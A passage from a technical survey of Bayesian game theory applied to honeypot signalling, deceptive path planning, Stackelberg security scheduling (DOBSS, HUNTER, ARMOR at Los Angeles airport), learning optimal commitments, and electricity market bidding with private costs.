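| **Real machine, left alone** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

Let $A$ be the intruder's gain from attacking a busy real machine divided by its loss from attacking a busy honeypot, here 30/110. Let $B$ be the same ratio for quiet machines, here 10/20. The equilibrium changes form at two proportions of honeypots,

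$$p_1 = \frac{A\gamma}{1 + A\gamma}, \qquad p_2 = \frac{A\gamma + B(1-\gamma)}{1 + A\gamma + B(1-\gamma)}.$$

If real machines look busy half the time, these are 12 per cent and about 28 per cent.

- Below $p_1$, honeypots always look busy and the intruder attacks everything.
- Between $p_1$ and $p_2$, honeypots randomise. The intruder attacks all quiet machines and 90 per cent of busy ones.
- Above $p_2$, honeypots randomise. The intruder leaves quiet machines alone and attacks 80 per cent of busy ones.

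The attack rates must leave a honeypot indifferent between looking busy and looking quiet. If the intruder attacks busy machines with probability $a_H$ and quiet ones with probability $a_L$, a honeypot earns $100a_H - 85$ by looking busy and $10a_L - 5$ by looking quiet. The two payoffs are equal at $a_H = 0.9$ when $a_L = 1$, and at $a_H = 0.8$ when $a_L = 0$.

Xu and colleagues score a network by the defender's total payoff per real machine. Below $p_2$, honeypots draw enough attacks to raise this score, so within each range the defender wants as many as possible. Above $p_2$, each extra honeypot lowers the total payoff by 5 and deters no further attacks, so the defender wants as few as possible. The best proportion is therefore always next to a threshold. With $\gamma = 0.5$, the score is −30 without honeypots, about −26.1 just below $p_2$ and −17.9 just above it. A defender that aims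 just above $p_2$ but falls slightly short, perhaps because it has misjudged the intruder's payoffs, loses about two thirds of the benefit of using honeypots.

Xu and colleagues also report that when $\gamma$ exceeds about 0.79, the defender should stay just below $p_1$ instead. This is inconsistent with their own formulas, which at $\gamma = 0.85$ give a score of −33.5 just below $p_1$ but −28.7 just above $p_2$. With these payoffs, the higher proportion is better for every value of $\gamma$.

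The paper then uses fictitious play to test whether players who start away from the equilibrium would reach it. In fictitious play, each side chooses its best response to the other's past behaviour. The honeypots count how often the intruder has attacked after each signal. The intruder knows $p$ and $\gamma$, and tracks the fraction $P$ of machines that have looked busy. It estimates that honeypots look busy with probability $\gamma + (P - \gamma)/p$, then uses Bayes' rule to update its belief about the machine it is facing.

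To prove convergence, Xu and colleagues rewrite the game as a table with two strategies for the honeypots and four for the intruder, and apply a theorem about fictitious play in tables of this shape. They treat the table's Nash equilibria as perfect Bayesian equilibria, which would be wrong for the entry game but is correct here because no signal is unexpected. The theorem assumes that players observe each other's whole strategy in every round, but each round of the algorithm reveals only one signal and one response. The proof therefore does not fully cover the learning rule, and the main evidence that the rule converges comes from two simulations.

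In a simulation of 100,000 rounds with $\gamma = 0.5$ and 28.9 per cent honeypots, the intruder's attack rates settled near 80 per cent for busy machines and zero for quiet ones after about 10,000 rounds. The score approached −17.9. With $\gamma = 0.85$ and 17.8 per cent honeypots, it approached −33.5. Learning therefore led the defender to the equilibrium for that proportion of honeypots, even though a different proportion would have given the defender a better result.

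No real intruder took part in either simulation. *From Reconnaissance to Response* criticises earlier honeypot signalling models for using abstract payoffs not tied to vulnerability scores or financial losses, and the payoffs here have the same weakness. The intruder also has to know the exact proportion of honeypots, which a defender has little reason to publish.

### Deception by movement

Rasmusen advised modellers to find a perfect Bayesian equilibrium by guessing plausible strategies and beliefs and then checking them, and thought algorithms were no use for this. Konicki, Chakraborty and Wellman (2026) have since developed a scalable algorithm for two-player games. Long games remain difficult because the number of possible histories grows quickly, but some have a structure that makes the equilibrium easier to find.

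*Deceptive Path Planning* (Rostobaya, Berneburg and colleagues, 2025) studies an attacker that travels through a network of routes towards one of two sites. Only the attacker knows which site is its target. After each step, the defender sees the movement and commits resources to one of the sites, in proportion to the length of the step. The attacker wants as few resources as possible at its target. It can mislead the defender by taking a detour, but unlike in the decoy example, deception has a drawback, because a longer route gives the defender more time to prepare.

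Call the site with the higher prior probability site 1, and let $c_t$ be the closest the attacker has come to it by step $t$. In equilibrium, after a step of length $w$, the defender commits that step's resources to site 1 with probability $(c_{t-1} - c_t)/w$, and otherwise to site 2. The expected addition to site 1 is thus $c_{t-1} - c_t$. If the attacker starts 3.5 units from site 1 and its first step brings it to 2 units away, the expected addition is 1.5. By the time the attacker reaches site 1, the expected additions total 3.5, whichever route it took.

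An attacker targeting site 1 therefore has no reason to prefer one route over another, as long as both avoid site 2. It can randomise, sometimes following the path that an attacker bound for site 2 would take. Rostobaya and colleagues choose the probabilities so that the defender's strategy remains optimal after it updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule. In their numerical experiments, these strategies had advantages over earlier methods that optimise only one side's behaviour.

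## Committing first: Bayesian Stackelberg equilibrium

Bayesian Stackelberg games reverse the order of moves in a signalling game. A leader with no private information publicly commits to a strategy, and a follower of unknown type observes the commitment before responding. A police force that patrols the same area for months is such a leader, because a burglar can watch the patrols before choosing a house. Researchers have applied these games to airport security and to virtual power plants, which pool many small generators and batteries.

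The games take their name from the economist Heinrich von Stackelberg, who showed that a firm gains an advantage if it can commit to its output before a rival chooses. In the example of the two generators, if firm 1 commits to an output $q_1$, firm 2's response averages $(80 - q_1)/2$ across its two cost levels, so firm 1 expects a profit of $q_1(40 - q_1/2)$. Its best commitment is 40 units, which gives an expected profit of 800, compared with 711 when the firms choose simultaneously.

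### Committing to a mixed strategy

A leader can also commit to probabilities. Paruchuri, Pearce and colleagues (2008), in *Playing Games for Security*, illustrate the benefit with this game, in which the leader's payoff comes first:

| | Follower plays c | Follower plays d |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader plays a** | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |
| **Leader plays b** | 1, 0 | 3, 2 |

If the players move simultaneously, the leader plays a, which earns it 1 more than b whatever the follower does. The follower's best response is c, so the leader gets 2. If the leader instead commits to b first, the follower plays d and the leader gets 3.

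The leader can do better still with a mixed commitment. If it plays a with probability $x$, the follower expects $x$ from c and $2(1-x)$ from d, so d is a best response as long as $x$ is at most 2/3. The leader earns $3 + x$ when the follower plays d, so it chooses the highest such $x$, 2/3, and earns 3.67. Above 2/3, the follower switches to c and the leader earns $1 + x$, which is never more than 2.

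The follower must see the leader's probabilities but not the action drawn from them. If the leader drew an action and announced it, the follower would answer a with c and b with d, and the leader would average only 2.33. *Learning and Approximating the Optimal Strategy to Commit To*, by Letchford, Conitzer and Munagala, stresses this difference between committing to a mixed strategy and randomising over which pure strategy to commit to.

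A leader that can commit to any mixed strategy can choose the one it would use in an equilibrium of the simultaneous game. The follower's equilibrium action is still a best response, so the leader does at least as well as in that equilibrium, as long as the follower does not break ties against the leader. But committing to a pure strategy can leave the leader worse off than in equilibrium. The company with two substations loses 4/3 on average in equilibrium, but would lose 2 if it committed to always guarding North.

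### The definition and its two conventions

Let $x_i$ be the probability that the leader plays action $i$, and let $p_t$ be the probability that the follower has type $t$. When the leader plays $i$ and a follower of type $t$ plays $j$, the leader gets $R^t_{ij}$ and the follower gets $C^t_{ij}$. Each type chooses a best response to the probabilities it observes,

$$j_t(x) \in \arg\max_j \sum_i x_i\, C^t_{ij},$$

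and in a Bayesian Stackelberg equilibrium the leader chooses $x$ to maximise

$$\sum_t p_t \sum_i x_i\, R^t_{i\,j_t(x)}.$$

The definition must also specify what the follower does when it has several best responses. Under the strong Stackelberg convention, it picks the one the leader likes most, and under the weak convention, it picks the one the leader likes least.

In the table game, the follower is indifferent at exactly $x = 2/3$. It then plays d under the strong convention, which gives the leader 3.67, and c under the weak convention, which gives the leader 1.67. Under the weak convention, the leader could get as close to 3.67 as it liked by playing a with probability slightly below 2/3, but it could never reach 3.67. No strategy would be best, so the game would have no equilibrium. Most researchers adopt the strong convention because it guarantees that a best commitment exists.

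*Quality-bounded Solutions for Finite Bayesian Stackelberg Games* (Jain, Kiekintveld and Tambe, 2011) defends the strong convention on the grounds that the leader can always induce the follower to break ties in its favour. The leader can do this in the table game, because any probability slightly below 2/3 makes d strictly better for the follower. But it could not if c and d always gave the follower the same payoff. The leader would then get 4 under the strong convention and only 2 under the weak one, and no small adjustment to its strategy would break the tie.

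Even when a small adjustment works, the best commitment often leaves the follower nearly indifferent between two actions, so a follower who slightly misjudges the probabilities may choose the other one and greatly reduce the leader's payoff.

### A follower of unknown type

Now suppose the follower has two possible types. Type 1 has the payoffs in the table. Type 2 gets 1 when the actions are (a, c) or (b, d), and 0 otherwise. The leader's payoffs are the same against both types.

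Type 2 expects $x$ from c and $1 - x$ from d, so it switches to c when $x$ passes 1/2. Writing $p$ for the probability of type 1, the leader has three ranges to consider:

| Probability of a | Type 1 plays | Type 2 plays | Leader's best payoff in the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 1/2 | d | d | 3.5, at $x = 1/2$ |
| From 1/2 to 2/3 | d | c | $1.67 + 2p$, at $x = 2/3$ |
| Above 2/3 | c | c | 2, at $x = 1$ |

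The leader should therefore play a with probability 1/2 and earn 3.5, unless $p$ exceeds 11/12, in which case $1.67 + 2p$ is greater. Raising $x$ from 1/2 to 2/3 gains the leader 0.17 against type 1 but loses 1.83 against type 2, so it is worthwhile only if type 1 is more than 11 times as likely as type 2.

The leader does not need to know $p$ precisely in this game, unless $p$ is close to 11/12. Its best commitment is the same whether type 1 has a probability of 10 per cent or 90 per cent. Near 11/12, a small change in $p$ can move the best commitment from 1/2 to 2/3, and choosing the wrong one could greatly reduce the leader's payoff if the prior were badly mistaken.

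### Why many types make the problem hard

With one follower type, the leader can consider each follower action in turn and find the best strategy that makes that action a best response. For action $j$, this means solving

$$\max_x \sum_i x_i R_{ij} \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_i x_i C_{ij} \ge \sum_i x_i C_{ih} \ \text{ for every } h,$$

where the $x_i$ are non-negative and sum to 1. This is a linear program, so a computer can solve it quickly. The leader solves one for each follower action and keeps the best result. In the table game with type 1 alone, the program for d gives 3.67 and the program for c gives 2.

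When the follower has several types, the leader must fix an action for each type to make the problem linear. Jain and colleagues calculate that ten types with five actions each require 9,765,625 linear programs. Conitzer and Sandholm proved in *Computing the Optimal Strategy to Commit To* (2006) that finding the leader's best commitment is NP-hard when the follower has many types.

Letchford and colleagues showed that even a good approximation is hard to compute in general. Their proof starts from the problem of finding the largest set of points in a network with no links between them. Each point becomes a follower type, and the payoffs prevent the leader from getting both of two linked types to take the action it wants. To get as many types as possible to take that action, the leader must therefore find a large set of unlinked points. The result holds even when followers have only two actions.

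With $\tau$ types and non-negative payoffs for the leader, no fast algorithm can guarantee much more than a fraction $1/\tau$ of the best payoff, unless every problem in NP has a fast solution. The leader can achieve that fraction on average by picking one type uniformly at random and playing the best commitment against that type alone. With probability $1/\tau$ the leader picks the follower's real type, and then does at least as well against that follower as the best overall commitment would.

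The problem is much easier if the leader has few actions. In the example, the two types have four combinations of responses, but no value of $x$ makes type 1 play c while type 2 plays d. More generally, if the leader has two actions and each follower type has two, each type switches at most once as $x$ rises from 0 to 1. With 20 such types, there are over a million combinations of responses but at most 21 ranges of $x$ to check. *Learning to Play Multi-Follower Bayesian Stackelberg Games* (Personnat, Lin and colleagues, 2025) proves that for any fixed number of leader actions, the number of combinations that can occur grows only polynomially with the number of types. A computer can list these combinations and solve a linear program for each.

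### The DOBSS program

Security agencies often have hundreds of possible patrol plans, so they cannot rely on that shortcut. Paruchuri and colleagues developed DOBSS (Decomposed Optimal Bayesian Stackelberg Solver) for such cases. It expresses the whole problem as one mixed-integer linear program, a linear program where some variables must be whole numbers.

Let $q^t_j$ be 1 if type $t$ plays action $j$ and 0 if it does not. The leader's expected payoff contains the products $x_i q^t_j$, which a linear program cannot handle. DOBSS replaces each product with a new variable $z^t_{ij}$, and adds a variable $v_t$ for the highest payoff that type $t$ can get. It then maximises

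$$\sum_t \sum_i \sum_j p_t\, R^t_{ij}\, z^t_{ij}$$

subject to these conditions for every type $t$, leader action $i$ and follower action $j$:

1. $\sum_i \sum_j z^t_{ij} = 1$. The probabilities for each type add up to 1.
2. $\sum_j z^t_{ij} \le 1$. No leader action has a probability above 1. This already follows from the previous line, because the $z^t_{ij}$ cannot be negative.
3. $q^t_j \le \sum_i z^t_{ij} \le 1$. If type $t$ plays $j$, all the probability for that type falls on outcomes in which it plays $j$.
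4. $\sum_j q^t_j = 1$. Each type plays exactly one action.
5. $0 \le v_t - \sum_i C^t_{ij} \big(\sum_h z^t_{ih}\big) \le (1 - q^t_j)M$. The inner sum, over all follower actions $h$, equals $x_i$. The left inequality makes $v_t$ at least as large as the type's payoff from any action. The right one forces the chosen action to achieve $v_t$, so that it is a best response. For the other actions, the large constant $M$ makes the right inequality irrelevant.
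6. $\sum_j z^t_{ij} = \sum_j z^1_{ij}$. The leader plays $i$ with the same probability against every type, because it cannot see which type it faces.
7. $z^t_{ij} \in [0,1]$, $q^t_j \in \{0,1\}$, and $v_t$ can be any number.

In the two-type example with $p = 1/2$, the solution sets $z^t_{ad} = z^t_{bd} = 1/2$ for both types and every other $z$ to zero, which gives 3.5. Without line 6, the program would choose a separate strategy for each type and return 3.58, which is unattainable.

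The older approach converted the game into an ordinary one by treating each combination of the types' actions as a single follower action. In that expanded game, the follower's payoff is a weighted sum of the types' payoffs, and each type's action affects only its own term. A combination is therefore a best response exactly when each type's action in it is a best response. This lets DOBSS check each type separately, without listing the combinations. With 14 types and two actions each, the expanded table has 16,384 columns, while DOBSS needs 28 integer variables.

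With DOBSS, the solver might still have to search all 16,384 permitted combinations of values for those 28 variables in the worst case. In practice, it usually discards large groups of combinations at once by showing that none in the group can beat the best solution found so far.

Paruchuri and colleagues tested DOBSS on randomly generated games where a robot patrols two houses in a chosen order and a burglar picks one house to rob. They compared it with solving a separate linear program for every combination, and gave each method 30 minutes:

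| Houses | Separate linear programs | DOBSS with 14 burglar types |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | About 1,000 seconds for 14 types | Under 0.1 seconds |
| 3 | No more than 7 types | Under 10 seconds |
| 4 | No more than 5 types | Under 400 seconds |

DOBSS was also faster than ASAP, an earlier approximate method that likewise avoids the expansion. For five to seven houses, ASAP took 62 per cent longer on average. It also sometimes wrongly reported that a game had no solution, including in about a fifth of the games with seven houses.

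The tests also measured how much the robot gained by committing first. With two or three houses, the robot earned as much in its best Nash equilibrium as it did with the optimal commitment. With four houses, it earned almost 8 per cent less in that equilibrium.

### Faster solvers

Jain and colleagues found that DOBSS could not handle more than about 10 types when each player had 20 actions. Their solver, HBGS, returns to the separate linear programs but is designed to avoid solving most of them. It first solves small games that contain only some of the types, then uses the results to rule out combinations in larger games.

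If an action is never a best response for a follower type in a smaller game with only some of the types, it can't become one when the leader also faces the others. Removing such actions reduces the number of combinations to check. With five types and ten actions each, ruling out two actions per type cuts the number from 100,000 to 32,768.

Solving the small games also gives an upper bound on the leader's payoff from each remaining combination. In the two-type example with $p = 1/2$, the leader can earn at most 3.67 from type 1 if that type plays d, and 2 if it plays c. The corresponding limits for type 2 are 3.5 and 2. If both types play d, the leader can therefore earn at most 3.58, the average of 3.67 and 3.5. No other combination allows more than 2.83, so HBGS would solve the linear program for both playing d, find a payoff of 3.5, and stop. This saves nothing with two types, because solving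 the small games already takes four linear programs, as many as there are combinations. With many types, there are far fewer small games than combinations.

On random games with 6 types and 30 actions per player, HBGS took 231 seconds on average, compared with 12,594 seconds for DOBSS. With 5 actions per player, HBGS solved games with 50 types in about 55 minutes. It can also stop early once its best solution is close enough to the upper limit. In games with 6 types, 50 actions and payoffs of up to 100, accepting a loss of up to 10 units cut the time from about 12 hours to 40 minutes.

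*A Unified Method for Handling Discrete and Continuous Uncertainty* (Yin and Tambe, 2012) introduced HUNTER, a solver that calculates these limits differently. HUNTER starts without assigning an action to any type. As $x$ rises from 0 to 1, the leader's payoff against one type climbs steadily, drops by 2 when the type switches from d to c, and then climbs again. HUNTER replaces this graph with the lowest curve that lies on or above it and never bends upwards. Adding these curves together, weighted by each type's probability, gives an upper limit that a linear program can maximise.

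Suppose type 1 has a probability of 0.9. The curve for type 1 peaks at 3.67 when $x = 2/3$. The curve for type 2 peaks at 3.5 when $x = 1/2$ and falls linearly to 2 at $x = 1$, passing through 3 at $x = 2/3$. The weighted sum is highest at $x = 2/3$, where it is $0.9 \times 3.67 + 0.1 \times 3 = 3.6$. The leader's true payoff there is 3.47, so the best payoff lies between 3.47 and 3.6.

HUNTER then splits the problem by type 2's action. If type 2 plays d, $x$ can be at most 1/2, and the limit falls to 3.5, which the leader achieves at $x = 1/2$. If type 2 plays c, $x$ must be at least 1/2, and the limit is 3.47. The second case cannot beat 3.5, so the search ends without assigning an action to type 1.

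For larger games, HUNTER always explores the case with the highest limit next. It splits each linear program into a main problem and a small one for each type, and reuses the constraints it has already generated when it splits a case. With 5 actions per player, it solved games with 50 types in an average of 17.7 seconds, while neither HBGS nor DOBSS finished within an hour. HBGS had earlier been reported to solve games of this size in just under an hour, and Yin and Tambe attribute such differences to their using different optimisation software. HUNTER solved games with 200 types in about 20 minutes, examining an average of 5,328 cases out of about $10^{139}$ possible combinations of responses.

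This capacity also lets HUNTER handle continuous uncertainty. The modeller draws random samples of the unknown quantities, such as the follower's payoffs, and treats each sample as an equally likely type.

### Checkpoints and dog patrols at Los Angeles airport

The best-known use of DOBSS is ARMOR, a scheduling program for the police at Los Angeles International Airport. Pita, Jain and colleagues describe its design and first months of use in *Deployed ARMOR Protection*. The police had too few officers to watch every road and terminal all the time, and an attacker could learn any regular schedule by observing it. From August 2007, ARMOR chose when and where to place vehicle checkpoints on the roads into the airport, and from November it also assigned dog patrols to terminals.

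In ARMOR's model, the police are the leader and the follower is one of several types of attacker, such as an amateur or a well-financed terrorist. Each type picks a road or terminal to attack, or decides not to attack. The payoffs depend on the damage an attack would cause and the chance of stopping it, which is lower at a busy checkpoint because a suspicious car is harder to spot. The game is not zero-sum, since an attacker may benefit from the publicity even if caught.

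The largest game was for the dog patrols. The police had 784 possible assignments, and each of four attacker types had eight options: attacking one of seven terminals or not attacking. DOBSS solved it within 80 seconds. The method with separate linear programs could not finish within 20 minutes when there were more than two attacker types.

ARMOR draws each schedule at random from the probabilities that DOBSS calculates. Suppose two checkpoints are available for three roads, and the best strategy covers roads A and B 70 per cent of the time and each of the other two pairs 15 per cent of the time. Road C would then have a checkpoint 30 per cent of the time, so an attacker could not count on finding it unguarded. Officers can also require or forbid a checkpoint at a particular time, for instance because of new intelligence. Frequent changes would undo the optimal probabilities, so ARMOR warns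 officers when they force an unlikely choice or forbid a likely one. The police disliked the first dog patrol schedules, which were very detailed, and preferred a looser version that let officers respond to events.

Pita and colleagues first evaluated the schedules inside the model. With one checkpoint and one of the tested mixes of attacker types, ARMOR's strategy gave the police a payoff of −1.72, compared with −2.11 for choosing every option equally often. For dog patrols, three teams following ARMOR's strategy did better than six placed uniformly at random, with payoffs on the Friday schedule, for example, of 1.37 for the three teams and −1.47 for the six.

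DOBSS chooses the strategy that maximises this payoff, so with the same resources it could not have scored lower than uniform randomisation. The results therefore indicate how large the advantage would be if the model's payoffs and attackers were accurate, but do not test whether they are. The police had also previously tended to alternate checkpoints, using one on one day and leaving it closed the next, rather than randomise uniformly. The evaluation did not estimate how well that earlier practice would have worked.

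A separate test varied the probabilities of two attacker types and found that the best strategy for placing two checkpoints hardly changed between 0.1 and 0.9. An error in the prior within that range would therefore have mattered little for that game, though the test did not vary the payoffs.

The field evidence is more limited. Records from two weeks show that the schedules changed. One checkpoint accounted for about 5 per cent of placements in the first week and 24 per cent in the second, and another went from none to 14 per cent. The police were pleased with the program and spent less time on scheduling. They also made several arrests at ARMOR-scheduled checkpoints, typically of people trying to bring weapons into the airport by car. Pita and colleagues acknowledge that this was not a controlled experiment and that ARMOR's schedule was not necessarily responsible for the arrests. There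 was no comparison group to show how many arrests another schedule would have produced, and no data on whether attackers watched the checkpoints or stayed away because of them.

Jain and colleagues report that the airport had been using DOBSS for more than three years by 2011. The US Federal Air Marshals Service was also using a Stackelberg solver to schedule marshals on some international flights, but its model did not include multiple attacker types.

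### Learning what to commit to

All these solvers need the follower's payoffs and type probabilities as inputs. A leader who plays the same game repeatedly might be able to learn them instead. Letchford and colleagues studied a leader facing a follower with one type and unknown payoffs. In the table game, the leader could play a with probability 1/2 and see the follower play d, then try 3/4 and see c, then try 5/8, and so on. Each round halves the range in which the follower's switching point can lie, so ten rounds would locate it to within 0.001.

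With more actions, the leader has to find the boundaries between regions of strategies. The algorithm first samples strategies at random until it has found a point in every region above a minimum size. It then uses the same halving method to find enough points on each boundary to reconstruct it. The number of rounds grows polynomially with the number of actions and the required precision.

The method assumes that the follower responds only to the current round, or that a new follower appears each time. Otherwise, a follower could mislead the leader by deliberately responding badly at first. Letchford and colleagues also doubted that the method was practical for security, because the leader may suffer damaging attacks while it experiments. They thought it more promising for electronic commerce.

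Later work measures this cost as regret, the total amount a leader loses by not having used the best commitment from the start. If $u(x)$ is the expected payoff from committing to $x$, $x^*$ is the best commitment and $x^r$ is the strategy used in round $r$, the regret after $T$ rounds is

$$\mathrm{Reg}(T) = T\,u(x^*) - \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{r=1}^{T} u(x^r)\right].$$

A learning method is called no-regret if this total grows more slowly than $T$, so that the average loss per round shrinks towards zero. For example, when regret grows in proportion to $\sqrt{T}$, playing four times as many rounds halves the average loss.

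Personnat and colleagues studied a leader with $m$ actions facing $n$ followers, each with $K$ possible types and $A$ actions. The leader knows the payoffs of every type but not how likely the types are, and the followers do not affect one another's payoffs. The guarantees depend on whether the leader learns the followers' types after each round or sees only their actions. Leaving out logarithmic factors, regret grows no faster than these bounds:

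| What the leader sees after each round | Bound on regret |
|---|---|
| Types, which are independent across followers | $\sqrt{\min\{m,\, nK\}\,T}$ |
| Types, which may be correlated | $\sqrt{\min\{m,\, K^n\}\,T}$ |
| Actions only | $\min\{\sqrt{n^m K^m A^{2m} m},\; K^n\}\,\sqrt{T}$ |

They also proved that no method can guarantee regret below the order of $\sqrt{\min\{m, nK\}\,T}$ in any of these cases.

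When the leader sees types that may be correlated, it can achieve the bound by playing, in each round, the strategy that would have earned the most against all the types seen so far. This works even with many followers, because the leader only needs to estimate how well its own strategies perform. It doesn't need the probability of each combination of types, and twenty followers with three types each have about 3.5 billion combinations, far too many to estimate. Within a region of strategies where no type changes its response, the leader's expected payoff is a linear function of the probabilities it assigns to its actions, so a moderate number of rounds gives accurate estimates for every strategy in the region. The number of regions enters the bound only through its logarithm.

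If the leader sees only actions, it can still pool what it learns within a region, because each type responds with the same action throughout the region. One of the two methods for this case treats each region like a slot machine with unknown winnings, and repeatedly chooses the region whose payoff could plausibly be the highest, given how often the leader has tried it. The number of regions matters much more here, since the leader has to try each one at least once. Personnat and colleagues leave open whether any method can keep regret polynomial in the numbers of followers, types and leader actions.

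*Learning in Bayesian Stackelberg Games With Unknown Follower's Types* (Bollini, Bacchiocchi and colleagues, 2026) drops the assumption that the leader knows each type's payoffs. It proves that a leader who sees only actions then has no general no-regret method, even against a single follower. If storing each payoff takes up to $B$ bits, then for any learning method there is a game of about $2^{2B}$ rounds in which regret is of the same order, so the leader loses a constant amount per round on average. The game needs only a small, fixed number of actions and types.

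The proof constructs about $2^{2B}$ games that look almost identical to the leader. In each, the leader earns something only if its strategy falls within one small region, where every type takes the one action that benefits the leader. The games' regions do not overlap, and the leader observes the same behaviour everywhere outside them. The halving method fails because no observation helps locate the right region, so the leader can only try one region after another. With 32-bit payoffs, that could take on the order of $2^{64}$ rounds, or about 18 billion billion.

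The result concerns the worst case, so a particular game may be much easier. It also does not rule out learning over far more than $2^{2B}$ rounds when the payoffs need only a few bits. Still, the assumptions are realistic for a grid operator, who may find out which substation an intruder attacked without ever learning the intruder's type or goals.

If the leader does learn the follower's type after each round, Bollini and colleagues give a method whose regret grows roughly as $\sqrt{T}$, even though the leader starts with no knowledge of the payoffs. The method works in stages. In each one, the leader

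1. estimates how often each type appears;
2. maps the best responses of the types that appear often enough to matter;
3. discards every strategy that is clearly worse than the best one found;
4. halves the permitted error for the next stage.

The leader can postpone learning about rare types, because a mistake about them adds little regret until the permitted error becomes small. Experimenting also adds less regret over time, since the leader tests only strategies that have survived the earlier stages. The guarantee is useful only for a leader with few actions, because regret can grow exponentially with the number of actions. Earlier research had shown that no method can avoid this growth, even when the follower has only one type.

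## Electricity markets: bidding with private costs and private demand

Generators in a wholesale electricity market usually submit sealed offers at about the same time, so none commits first and the relevant concept is again Bayesian Nash equilibrium. The market operator ranks the offers from lowest to highest price and accepts them in that order until supply meets demand. Most markets use uniform pricing, where every accepted generator receives the price of the highest accepted offer.

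Suppose three plants of 100 MW each offer power at 20, 35 and 60 per MWh, and demand is 150 MW. The operator accepts all of the first plant's output and half of the second's, and pays both 35 per MWh. If one company owns both of these plants, it can raise the second plant's offer to 55, still below the third plant's 60, and earn 20 more on every MWh it sells. *Strategic Bidding in a Multi-Unit Auction*, a study of the daily auction in England and Wales, found evidence of strategic increases of this kind.

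Generators' private information varies between markets. In *Strategic Supply Function Competition with Private Information*, Vives (2008) lists plant availability, the water left in reservoirs and the terms of fuel contracts as examples. Under a take-or-pay gas contract, for example, the next unit of gas costs nothing until the company has used the amount it must pay for anyway, and outsiders do not know when that will happen. Each hydroelectric company makes its own estimate of what its water would earn if saved for later. In Texas, traders know their rivals' generating costs fairly well, but not how much power those rivals have already sold under private contracts.

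Ferrero, Rivera and Shahidehpour (1998) gave an early Bayesian treatment of an electricity market with private costs in *Application of games with incomplete information for pricing electricity*. Each participant in their power pool knows its own operating costs but not its opponents', so a participant's type is its cost. The participants bid, and an independent operator looks for the lowest price that satisfies demand. Ferrero et al. used Harsanyi's method to turn this into a game of complete but imperfect information, then solved it for a Nash equilibrium.

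### Uniform pricing and pay-as-bid

A small pool with two producers illustrates such an equilibrium. Each producer can supply 100 MW, demand is 150 MW, and the operator will pay at most 100 per MWh. The producers' costs per MWh are independent and uniformly distributed between 20 and 40. Each must offer its whole capacity at a single price, so the producer with the lower offer sells 100 MW and the other sells 50 MW. Each producer is pivotal, meaning that its rival cannot meet demand alone.

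Under uniform pricing, both receive the higher of the two offers. Under pay-as-bid, or discriminatory pricing, each receives its own. If both producers use the same strategy, the equilibrium offers are:

| Producer's cost | Offer under uniform pricing | Offer under pay-as-bid |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 | 65 |
| 30 | 66.93 | 78.33 |
| 40 | 100 | 100 |

Under uniform pricing, the lowest-cost producer can offer power at cost because its rival's offer will set the price, whereas under pay-as-bid it has to include its profit in its own offer. Buyers pay an average of 77.78 per MWh under both designs. In either one, a producer with a cost of 40 sells 50 MW at 100 and makes 3,000 an hour. A producer with a slightly lower cost earns that difference as extra profit on every unit it expects to sell, and since expected sales at each cost are the same in both designs, expected profits must be the same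 too.

Holmberg and Wolak (2018), in *Comparing auction designs where suppliers have uncertain costs and uncertain pivotal status*, proved that uniform pricing and pay-as-bid cost buyers the same whenever the producers' private signals about costs are independent. If the signals are affiliated, which roughly means that a high signal for one producer makes a high signal for the other more likely, buyers pay less under uniform pricing. Under uniform pricing, a low-cost producer's revenue depends on the offer of a rival that probably has low costs too, so the producer keeps less of its cost advantage. This result counts against repeated calls for electricity markets to switch to pay-as-bid.

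However, uniform pricing can have other equilibria. In the example, one producer could always ask for 100 while the other always offers 20. The first sells only 50 MW, but to sell more it would have to bid below 20, and it would then receive only 20. Buyers therefore always pay 100. Holmberg and Wolak show that the equilibrium under uniform pricing is unique unless both producers are certain to be pivotal, as they are here, while the equilibrium under pay-as-bid is unique even in that case.

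### Supply functions and the news in a high price

Many markets let a generator submit a supply function instead of a single price. In Spain's day-ahead market, a bid for one production unit can contain up to 25 price-quantity pairs. A generator can therefore make its output depend on the market price, which depends on what its rivals know.

In Vives's model, $n$ firms face the demand curve $p = \alpha - \beta \tilde{x}$, where $\tilde{x}$ is average output per firm. Producing $x_i$ costs firm $i$ an amount $\theta_i x_i + \lambda x_i^2/2$. The cost parameters $\theta_i$ are normally distributed with variance $\sigma_\theta^2$, and any two of them have correlation $\rho$. Firm $i$ does not know $\theta_i$ exactly, but sees a signal $s_i$ equal to $\theta_i$ plus independent noise with variance $\sigma_\varepsilon^2$. It then submits a linear supply function,

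$$X(s_i, p) = b - a s_i + c p.$$

The coefficient $a$ gives its response to the signal, and $c$ gives its response to the price. In equilibrium, each firm's output satisfies

$$p - E[\theta_i \mid s_i, p] - \lambda x_i = d\,x_i, \qquad d = \frac{\beta}{n + \beta(n-1)c}.$$

The left side is the firm's margin, the price minus its expected marginal cost. The firm's price impact, $d$, is how far the price falls when the firm sells one more unit and its rivals respond along their supply functions. If rivals cut output sharply when the price falls, $c$ is large, $d$ is small and margins are thin.

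The expectation in this condition depends on the price as well as the signal. A high price is evidence that the other firms received signals of high costs and offered less. If costs are correlated, the firm should suspect that its own costs are higher than its signal indicates, so it should not expand its output as much as the price alone would justify. A firm learns nothing about its own costs from the price if costs are independent or if it already knows its own costs exactly.

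How much the price adds to the signal depends on

$$M = \frac{n\rho\,\sigma_\varepsilon^2}{(1-\rho)\big[\sigma_\varepsilon^2 + (1 + (n-1)\rho)\,\sigma_\theta^2\big]},$$

and the slope $c$ is the larger solution of

$$(1+M)\,c = \frac{1}{\lambda + d} - \frac{M}{\beta}.$$

A rise in the correlation or the noise raises $M$ and lowers $c$. Economists call this a steeper supply function, because they draw price on the vertical axis. As every firm becomes less responsive, each has more power over the price, so margins rise further. With five firms and $\beta$, $\lambda$ and both variances equal to 1, the results are:

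| Correlation of costs | Response to price, $c$ | Price impact, $d$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.12 |
| 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.17 |
| 0.5 | −0.20 | 0.24 |
| 0.9 | −0.82 | 0.58 |

Noise has a similar effect. If its variance rises from 1 to 4 at a correlation of 0.25, $d$ goes from 0.17 to 0.23.

When firms choose fixed quantities, as the two generators did earlier, $d$ is 0.20 here whatever the correlation or noise. Vives showed that supply functions can give higher margins than quantity competition, and that these margins approach the level of a perfect cartel as the correlation approaches 1. Economists had previously expected supply functions to give lower margins. A regulator who saw such high margins might wrongly conclude that the firms were colluding.

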